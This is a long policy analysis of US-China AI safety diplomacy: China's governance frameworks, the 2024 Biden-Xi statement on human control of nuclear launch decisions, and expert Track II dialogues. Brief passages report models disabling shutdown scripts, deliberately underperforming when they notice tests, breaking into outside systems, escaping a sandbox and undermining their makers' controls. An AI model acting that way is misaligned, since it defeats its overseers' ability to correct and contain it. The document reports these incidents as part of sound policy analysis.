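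TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes a box on incidents in which models disabled their shutdown scripts to keep working, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke into real outside systems to raise their scores. In the preface, the drafters write that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will escape human foresight and control. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) describes the government's release of the framework at its annual cybersecurity week. Amodei had published nearly the same worry about self-improvement two days earlier. The framework is too long to have been written in two days, so the drafters probably reached the point on their own.

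Senior leaders have used similar language, though with less detail. At Davos in 2025, Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and one of the Communist Party's seven top leaders, called unchecked AI competition a "gray rhino", meaning a likely but neglected threat. Ding compared safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate on a highway, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*.

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation (Geopolitechs, 2025). The plan included detailed safety proposals, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference found it unclear how anyone would carry them out.

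Xi Jinping took up the subject later than the regulators did. In January 2026, he warned about future technologies in general at a Politburo study session. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that his first known warning about loss of control of AI in particular came at the next Shanghai conference, in July 2026. There he called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control", and for constant work on measures "to forestall loss of control" (Xi 2026, *Full text*).

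Xi repeated the first of these points at the White House on 24 September 2026. He told Trump that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) quotes these words from the Chinese foreign ministry's account. Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) emphasized cooperation in general.

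Chinese officials therefore accept much of the shared-threat message. They describe a catastrophic danger to humanity, and in September 2026 they declared that no nation or company could create effective solutions alone, according to Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework* (2026). They differ from American advocates over joint limits. Beijing wants a global framework led by the United Nations, common technical standards and more help for developing countries. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), says it is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Even Framework 3.0 calls innovation and development the first priority.

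### What developers must do

The frameworks are not binding, and China's binding rules deal mostly with other dangers. Sheehan and Singer find that the main motive for those rules has been to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as lesser concerns. In April 2026, for example, the CAC and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions that tightened protection for children, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Legislators added a clause on AI when they revised the Cybersecurity Law, but it created no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

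China's closest thing to a rule on loss of control is a set of guidelines on AI agents that regulators issued in May 2026. They named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They also said users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards allow developers to hire outside safety assessors. Unlike Amodei, the government has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies.

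Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, describes the requirements on foundation models (the general models on which other products run) as modest. Those requirements could change quickly. Within four months, TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed to carry out Framework 1.0, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, are already in force. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may release. A foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research on a broader AI law.

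Americans who judge Beijing by its lack of binding rules on catastrophic risk should judge their own government by the same standard. The German Marshall Fund points out that the United States has no formal AI legislation either and relies on a nominally voluntary review of models before release.

### What the laboratories publish

Chinese companies do safety work but publish little about it. Lee (2026) surveys the record in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group concerned with technological competition. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Other Chinese companies later joined a domestic pledge. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research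 institute, has been more open and has published a framework that sets "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities.

Lee's explanation is that Chinese developers have more urgent things to fear than a future catastrophe. A model that produces politically forbidden content can endanger a developer's whole business, so developers focus on that risk.

Chinese AI companies took some steps on safety in 2026. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reports a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and restrictions by Kimi's makers on using the model for cyberattacks. The staged release matters because Chinese companies usually publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and cannot take them back afterward.

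*AI Policy in China*, by Concordia AI staff member Ng, describes Concordia as a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance. Concordia also tests models, and in May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia presented both findings as trends in frontier AI, so they do not show that Chinese laboratories are worse than American ones.

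Other tests are more directly relevant to China. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank examined coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute found in August 2026 that Kimi K3 had got around the sandbox meant to contain it. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research body, invites companies to register their models for safety tests and publicises the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), but participation is voluntary.

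### Is the concern sincere?

Some observers think Chinese concern is real and growing. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects official statements and traces a willingness to engage back to at least 2017. The statements don't prove that the speakers meant them, and MIRI, an American group that wants an international halt to building superintelligence, has an obvious reason to hope they did.

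Sheehan and Singer offer better evidence by examining whom Framework 2.0 was for. They conclude that its main audience was domestic, although it came with an official English translation and some calls for international cooperation. The CAC released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, but could have chosen the UN General Assembly the following week if it had written the framework to impress foreigners. Chinese officials had also used the first version to produce standards that Chinese companies must follow. Singer convenes unofficial talks between American and Chinese AI experts, so he also has some stake in the answer.

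China Daily (2025) reports that Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the framework aims to protect, among other things, the "long-term survival of humanity". The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, now chairs a TC260 working group on AI safety. At its first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's test results (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #26*). A scientist who worries about frontier risks therefore helps write the standards, although Lee judges that such scientists have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

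Sceptics think the language of safety serves other purposes, including diplomacy. Lu notes that Chinese officials treated the safety of foundation models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged. They began to speak more forcefully as the models approached the frontier, when China also wanted credibility as a global leader. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. The timing doesn't settle the question, because a government with more powerful models also has more to fear.

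Another possible motive is to get rid of American chip controls. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China objected strongly to the controls at the two governments' AI talks in Geneva in 2024, and sent a delegation led mainly by the foreign ministry's department for North America instead of the agencies that usually handle technical AI questions. In his Shanghai speech, Xi followed the sentence about human control with a call to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, described the speech as a rebuke to American curbs on sharing technology.

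The most troubling reading for Americans is that the party mainly wants to control its own people. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and "controllable" AI can mean AI that obeys its operators, resists hackers, runs on Chinese technology or follows the party's line. Lee asks whose control Xi has in mind when he calls for human control. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. He put political security first, warning that hostile forces might use fake video and automated accounts to stir up unrest. His remedies included stronger party leadership and more domestic technology, but not slower development. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) accepts the case for dialogue on catastrophic risks, but calls key parts of the Chinese state's approach "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer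 societies".

Wanting political control can still lead a government to genuinely fear losing control of AI. Sheehan and Singer observe that a system no human can control is also one the party cannot control. Few governments would object to that more strongly. Chinese leaders could therefore want what safety researchers want here, even without concern for humanity. But the two groups would disagree about a powerful system that obeyed the party perfectly. Beijing could call it safe, while people who use the race message regard it as the main danger.

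Chinese concern may be sincere but mild, which would be a harder problem for advocates. The state-affiliated think tank that tested the coding models also published a long report on AI safety. Its researchers accepted that advanced AI could escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because they thought it unlikely in the near term. They had little diplomatic reason to understate the danger. As in the game described earlier, a government that thinks the danger is small will race whatever its rival does, even if it sincerely believes in its own safety framework. The government's industrial policy is consistent with mild concern, since it aims for the adoption of AI agents and next-generation devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

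### Evidence that would tell the readings apart

A decision that required a sacrifice would be better evidence of the government's views than more speeches, which officials can give whether or not they mean them. If regulators stopped a leading Chinese company from releasing a model because it had deceived its evaluators, and the company lost customers, it would be hard to explain the decision as diplomacy. A law that made companies test for loss of control before release and publish the results would also be evidence, especially if officials enforced it as strictly as they enforce the rules on content.

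Arcesati could not tell whether discussion of limits on foreign access to Chinese models came from fear of the models or fear of leaking know-how. The details of any restriction would help show which, because a safety rule should cover releases in China as well as abroad, while a rule against leaks need only stop exports. China proposed new export controls on AI in October 2026, but Concordia AI's newsletter concluded that they did not mean the end of open-weight models. The proposed controls are therefore weak evidence of alarm about the models themselves.

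Washington could test the suspicion about chips by offering something useful for safety while leaving the chip controls in place. Beijing's agreement to an incident channel is weak evidence because the channel requires so little. The evidence would be stronger if Chinese technical agencies joined the talks and shared test results without asking for chips in return. Spending is another sign, and Arcesati suggests watching whether Xi's words lead to more technical safety research or only to tighter regulation of the industry.

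### Each names the other

Officials in each country also describe the other as a source of the danger. In the same September essay, Chen named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. American officials accuse China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, and China accuses the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examined China's advanced AI as a risk to American national security. After Amodei's essay, the Chinese foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

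Much of this concerns misuse by the rival. When Bessent speaks of "common threats" and Xi of "misuse and abuse", each can therefore agree with the other while thinking mainly of what the other's country might do. The two governments could easily sign a joint statement in such terms, and it would commit neither of them to much.

The summer's incidents do not fit this pattern well because they involved models from both countries. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to analyse the attack because more tightly restricted American models had been less useful.

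The danger is least shared when it comes to chips. TC260's Framework 3.0 lists "individual countries" using export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software and tools as one of the safety risks of AI. Amodei wants to keep those controls because he thinks they make the world safer. The two governments could therefore agree that AI safety is urgent and still draw opposite conclusions about export controls, the policy that divides them most.

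## What did Biden and Xi agree about nuclear weapons in 2024?

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, during the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. According to the White House's official summary, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had never made this statement before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, calls the affirmation the two presidents' first substantive joint statement on AI's dangers to national security in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026).

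### The two readouts

The presidents did not sign a document, but each government published its own account of the meeting, and both accounts include the sentence. The English account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), uses "stressed" where the American one uses "affirmed", but the words about human control are identical. In the Chinese-language text, which Han and Yang reported from Lima for the state news agency Xinhua, those words come at the end of a longer sentence about AI. Read literally, the Chinese could also mean that the two countries should uphold an existing decision to have humans control the use of nuclear weapons, though the difference hardly matters in practice.

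The sentence does not mention artificial intelligence, but its place in the readouts connects it to AI. In the American readout, it comes between a sentence on the need to address the risks of AI systems and one on developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The first Chinese readout had neither of these points, only a call for more international cooperation and "AI for good for all". But less than four hours later, the ministry published *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which had both. So the omission is not a sign that Beijing disagreed, though it may show which points Chinese officials most wanted people to notice.

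Sullivan called the result an agreement. Pranay Vaddi, who had worked on arms control for Biden's National Security Council (NSC), said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that getting the same sentence into two readouts counts as a win in nuclear diplomacy with China, but "I wouldn't call it an agreement".

### The steps before Lima

The idea began as a promise about American weapons. In 2021, a national commission on AI led by Eric Schmidt recommended restricting the use of AI to decide on nuclear strikes. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, told ChinaTalk that Defense Department officials found the idea weird and asked why anyone would hand over such a decision to AI. The idea got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy, partly because those officials had bigger things to argue about. In the review, the United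 States promises to keep "a human in the loop" for every critical step in advising the president on whether to start or stop using nuclear weapons, and in carrying out the president's decision. Britain and France made similar promises that year.

Other countries were harder to persuade. Sullivan announced that the United States would seek a global accord on the subject, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. In February 2023, the State Department included a line on nuclear weapons in a declaration of voluntary norms for military AI, but it removed the line by November. Bonnie Jenkins, the department's senior arms-control official, said the line might have been a "stumbling block" for states that were otherwise willing to sign, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023). Forty-five other countries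 had joined the declaration by then, but China had not.

Jenkins spoke two days before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. A Hong Kong newspaper had predicted that the presidents would pledge not to use AI in controlling nuclear warheads. They agreed only that experts from both governments would discuss the risks of AI. Sullivan was to keep talking about nuclear command with Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* suggests that Beijing held back because the two countries had hardly discussed military AI before, and because the Americans had already made the promise on their own and so had nothing to offer in return. Chinese officials may also have valued the idea less because a rival proposed it, a bias that psychologists call reactive devaluation.

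The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the first official talks between the two governments on AI. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Yang Tao of the Chinese foreign ministry led a delegation from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants, so the talks were not well suited to settling anything about nuclear weapons.

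The two delegations also wanted to discuss different things. The Americans raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), while the Chinese wanted to discuss American restrictions and a leading role for the United Nations. Geopolitechs, which translated the Chinese readout, saw very limited consensus and no material outcome. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, expected US-China relations to keep affecting such talks, because governments cannot fully separate AI from their other disputes. Sullivan concedes that the Geneva talks produced no significant results, but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work.

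Sullivan said the nuclear sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* partly credits unofficial talks between experts for the groundwork (see the next section). Beijing seems to have changed its position late. A reporter in Lima pointed out that China had refused a few months earlier to sign a Seoul summit document opposing the use of AI in nuclear launches. Asked what had changed, Sullivan replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today", according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). China may have agreed because the Lima sentence was less demanding than the earlier American texts.

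### What the sentence covers

A nuclear launch involves several steps, and the Lima sentence concerns one of them.

| Step | American promise of 2022 | Lima sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an attack and warning the leader | Human in the loop for critical actions | Not mentioned |
| Suggesting targets and ways to respond | Human in the loop for critical actions | Not mentioned |
| Deciding to use nuclear weapons | The president decides | Human control |
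| Carrying out the order | Human in the loop for critical actions | Not mentioned |

Even the American promise allows AI in the other steps, as long as people stay involved in them. McGuire says that some people misquote the policy as a ban on AI anywhere in nuclear command and control, the network of sensors, communications and procedures through which a leader directs nuclear forces. McGuire calls that reading "profoundly wrong" and expects AI to be hugely useful for early warning. An agreement to ban it there would therefore have met resistance in Washington as well as Beijing.

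Neither readout defines "human control". It could mean that nothing happens until a person acts ("human in the loop", in specialists' terms), or only that a person watches an automatic process and can stop it ("human on the loop"). *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, found that governments still had no shared understanding of such terms. The Lima sentence also doesn't specify which human must be in control. The American promise names the president, but a colonel with delegated authority would satisfy the Lima wording.

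It is also unclear how many decisions the sentence covers. Vaddi describes a future war in which a president approves one overall plan and autonomous weapons then find and strike the individual targets. No American nuclear weapon works like this today. McGuire thinks that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but that "all bets are off" after that. The text also supports a stricter reading, in which each strike is a separate decision to use a nuclear weapon.

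The two governments did not agree on any way to check each other's compliance. Checking would require each to reveal how its military uses AI, which Vaddi calls a well-kept secret. They also did not accept any legal obligation, so a later president could drop the policy without breaking a treaty.

### A human decision on a false warning

Suppose an early-warning system uses AI to combine satellite and radar data, and it wrongly reports, with 98 per cent confidence, that 200 missiles are on their way. A second AI program ranks the possible responses and puts a large counterattack first. The president, who has perhaps ten minutes to decide, reads the summary and orders the launch. This does not break the promise made in Lima, because a human made the decision.

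If officials kept it, the American promise of 2022 would offer more protection here than the Lima sentence, which doesn't require anyone to check the warning. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, having a human in the loop has in practice meant that someone must "verify and analyze the information" coming from the command system.

Such checks have mattered before. Brookings describes the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose sensors mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would be much larger, so he did not recommend retaliation. A good AI system might have recognised the reflections, but it might also have followed the prevailing doctrine, which called for a quick response. If an AI had reported 200 missiles, as in the example above, Petrov would also have lost his reason for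 doubt.

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose estimating this danger in the way that engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident, by working out how likely it is that every safeguard fails. Here is an example with invented numbers. AI produces a serious false warning once in ten years. Backup systems miss the error one time in 100, and human operators miss it one time in ten. The president orders a launch on one in ten of the false warnings that get through. The chance of an accidental launch is then

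1/10 × 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1 in 100,000 a year.

Saltini and Pan suggest 1 in 10 million a year as a possible limit, so this system's risk would be 100 times the limit. If the operators came to trust the AI and missed half of its errors instead of a tenth, the risk would rise to 1 in 20,000, even with the same number of people in the loop. The real figure could be higher, because the calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Operators who get their data from the same faulty AI may all make the same mistake.

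Saltini and Pan argue that without a numerical limit of this kind, promises of human control provide little more than "an illusion of safety", though they admit that the risk may be impossible to measure with confidence. AI could also make a mistaken launch less likely, since faster and more accurate detection would give a president more time to think. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that many experts who worry about AI in nuclear decisions also see this benefit. The example therefore shows that much of the danger remains even when humans control the final decision, but not that AI should stay out of early warning.

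### Did either side give anything up?

Sullivan told reporters in Lima that there was no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. But "you need to start somewhere", he said, and human control over the decision to use them was "a good place to start". He was more worried about the long term, when two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on almost anything about either technology.

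Critics think the agreement was too easy a starting point. Before the Woodside meeting, Joe Wang, a former NSC official, told Breaking Defense that any agreement with China would be "low-hanging fruit" and that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to keep AI away from the control of nuclear weapons. The Americans had already promised more in 2022. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that they also wrote a prohibition into a national security memo a month before Lima, but it still calls the outcome a "big victory" for Biden. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI is not going to start a nuclear war any time soon, which would mean the presidents ruled out something that was already unlikely.

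Sullivan answers that "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit" with Beijing on serious security questions. Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China showed some distance from its partner by accepting it. These points are a good answer to the claim that the sentence was easy to get, but they don't show that either military changed its plans, and Sullivan doesn't claim that they do.

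The promise could still matter later, because the weaker nuclear power has more reason to break it. RSIS cites an estimate that China had about 500 warheads in early 2024 and the United States had 3,708. A ban on automated launch might therefore one day disadvantage China more than the United States.

### What advocates can take from it

The Center for AI Policy, an American group that campaigned for AI safety rules, saw the statement as a first step. In *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear*, the group warned that the statement was not binding and might never lead to a formal agreement. It also thought an agreement on nuclear weapons would be far easier to reach than one on other autonomous weapons.

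Advocates can fairly cite Lima as evidence that the two rivals can state a common limit without first settling their other disputes, since Xi attacked American export controls at the same meeting and Biden defended them. But they agreed on little else. Cyberattacks are on most lists of the dangers that the two countries are supposed to share, yet when Biden raised Chinese attacks on civilian infrastructure, Xi replied that there was no evidence of any.

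The Lima statement is weaker evidence that the two governments are concerned about losing control of AI. It commits them only to keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. A government could keep that promise while its companies raced to build AI systems that nobody could stop. The line in the American readout about addressing "the risks of AI systems" is more relevant, but it is so general that an official worried only about biased chatbots could accept it.

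### Since Lima

Sullivan said that the incoming Trump administration had given no assurances that it would honour the understanding. Nearly a year later, Mennesson and Harjani wrote in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2025) that both countries were still not transparent about the role of AI in their nuclear command systems.

The Trump administration has since reached a broader understanding with Xi, though the details come only from the administration. Together, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) report that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to speed up work on military crisis communications. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Scott Bessent said on television that the two had agreed that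 "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", where "SI" is the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

This would extend the Lima principle to conventional weapons. It would presumably cover a nuclear launch too, although Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in those remarks. The scope is uncertain because he then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A drone that chose its own target might break the broader rule but not this narrower one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against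 "dangerous" Chinese models.

There is little direct evidence of how either American party received the Lima sentence. The most visible praise from Democrats came from members of the administration that had negotiated it. After Woodside, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) judged that Biden had to avoid appearing conciliatory because both Republicans and Democrats were hostile to China. He called Xi a "dictator" again at the Woodside press conference. By the Lima meeting, Trump had won the election and Biden had two months left in office.

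Trump voiced concern about AI and nuclear weapons in May 2024, according to the Center for AI Policy. Two years later, Bessent counted the Shenzhen understanding among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. Administrations of both parties have therefore claimed credit for agreeing with Xi that humans should stay in charge of weapons. Neither understanding needed congressional approval, so members of Congress did not have to vote on a deal with China.

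## What have unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts achieved?

American and Chinese experts began meeting privately in October 2019 to discuss AI and national security, five years before Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing organise these meetings. Leading AI scientists from China and the West have also met in a separate series since 2023. Members of both groups say governments have used their work, but most of the public evidence for this comes from the participants themselves.

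### How Track II talks work

Track II talks let experts try out an idea without committing a government to it. Professors and retired officials from both countries can jointly propose a rule on nuclear weapons without either government having offered anything. If a serving American official proposed the same rule, Beijing would have to respond, and might refuse because the proposal was American. R. David Edelman, who has taken part in the Brookings talks, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" and can use as much or as little of the results as they like. He adds that serving officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies.

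DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes one group's talks. The members, who include Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, started with broad principles about military AI, then acted out a scenario in which a weapon from one invented country kills a pilot from another, and the first country blames the algorithm. They realised that nobody would believe this explanation in a real crisis, so they began drafting standards for testing such weapons and investigating accidents. Before the group met in Thailand in May 2024, the American members discussed their plans with Pentagon officials and arranged to report back afterwards.

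A former American official who took part in the talks told DefenseScoop that former officials can "basically debrief over a beer" with old colleagues, and "you hope the same thing happens on the Chinese side". The American participants can therefore only guess who in Beijing hears about the talks.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS): Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from AI companies, supports the series. The organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, describes the first four meetings, and International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world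 to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) covers the fifth meeting. The four founders signed all five statements.

| Meeting | Others who signed | What they called for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
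| Beijing, March 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI; Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister; Zhang Peng, head of the AI company Zhipu; Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | Hinton; Fu; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Sam Bowman of Anthropic | Emergency agreements, proof of safety before release, and research on verification |
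| Shanghai, July 2025 | Hinton; Fu; Bowman; Dan Hendrycks; Wei Kai of CAICT, a Chinese government research body | Safety tests, red lines that an international body would help to verify, and AI that is safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Other AI researchers and governance experts | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The first meeting took place on 18–20 October 2023, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The organisers wrote in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) that its purpose included preventing human extinction. At the meeting, Russell said that if companies could not show that their systems were safe, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop", as quoted in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China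 and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

The Beijing statement was more specific. One of its red lines, quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, was that no AI should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The next day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organisers write that the officials, whom they do not name, "expressed enthusiasm".

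In Venice, the scientists worked on how to enforce the red lines. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) gives their plan. Each country's AI safety authority would make developers register their models, report incidents and, above certain levels of capability, prove that a model was safe before releasing it. Independent auditors would check that developers complied. The authorities would also agree in advance what to do if a model crossed a danger threshold.

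The Shanghai meeting focused on deception. The signatories wrote that some AI systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' controls. They again presented their statement to senior Chinese officials, and Concordia AI reports that Hinton privately discussed AI safety with officials that month.

The London signatories focused on cyberattacks instead of loss of control, which had dominated the Shanghai meeting. In the text reproduced in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they warn that within a year, people with very few resources will be able to carry out some cyberattacks that once required a state. They want a legal compact, instead of voluntary promises, in which governments and developers agree on the capabilities that would require testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. They say the United States and China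 have particular responsibility. They mention loss of control only near the end, as something for which the world should start preparing.

The change makes the statement easier for both governments to accept, but less useful to people who want to limit superintelligence, because a government could accept nearly all of the statement and keep racing to build it.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

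The Brookings series grew out of a forum that Tsinghua hosted in July 2019, where Brookings staff approached Fu Ying, the founding chair of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. The two teams had met 14 times by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Two philanthropic organisations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for the talks.

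Several participants explained their methods in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Early on, each side wrote memos about how AI systems can fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought these were among the most useful things the teams did. A country that thinks its rival doesn't understand the dangers will expect it to be reckless, and so has a reason to cut corners itself. The memos showed each team that the other did understand the dangers. In the game described earlier, this would raise p, the probability a government assigns to its rival being cautious, if the government listens to its experts.

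Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, designed scenarios for the group, including one about AI and nuclear weapons. She wrote them so that either country could have caused the accident. When the teams met in person, she put Americans and Chinese on the same side.

They also worked on a glossary. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published, but did not try to write shared ones. Xiao Qian, a member of the Chinese team, was encouraged that the five main nuclear powers had produced a joint glossary of nuclear terms after ten years of difficult discussions.

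Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that by April 2024 the American and Chinese teams agreed that AI weapons should follow the laws of war, that people should oversee them, and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They agreed less about AGI. Ryan Hass of Brookings said that his Chinese colleagues were more sceptical about when, or whether, it would arrive. Dong Ting of Tsinghua replied that many Chinese researchers and companies prefer improving practical systems to debating whether AI will surpass people. The teams' agreement on nuclear weapons is therefore poor evidence that both fear losing control of superintelligence.

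### Kissinger, Schmidt and the companies

Henry Kissinger had long experience with this kind of diplomacy. In 2009 he and a former Chinese state councillor, Tang Jiaxuan, chaired the first high-level Track II dialogue between the two countries, according to Beijing Review (2023). Ten years later, at a business forum in Beijing, he asked to join a session on AI, where he spoke alongside Eric Schmidt and Fu Ying. In *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, Fu recalls him asking whether the two countries could still cooperate on shared problems or were becoming true adversaries.

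Kissinger and Schmidt then wrote *The Age of AI* with Daniel Huttenlocher of MIT. They urged the two countries to start talks on AI and cyber weapons at several levels, so that each would at least know the other's red lines. Fu praises the book but writes that such appeals "do not reflect the U.S. government's actual position". Chinese officials who listened to famous former officials could therefore have misjudged what Washington would accept. Schmidt has continued to urge cooperation since Kissinger's death. *Google Ex-CEO Eric Schmidt Urges Global Cooperation on AI Rules* (Tang, 2025) reports that he called for international agreement on limits for AI in a July 2025 conversation with the former Microsoft executive Harry Shum.

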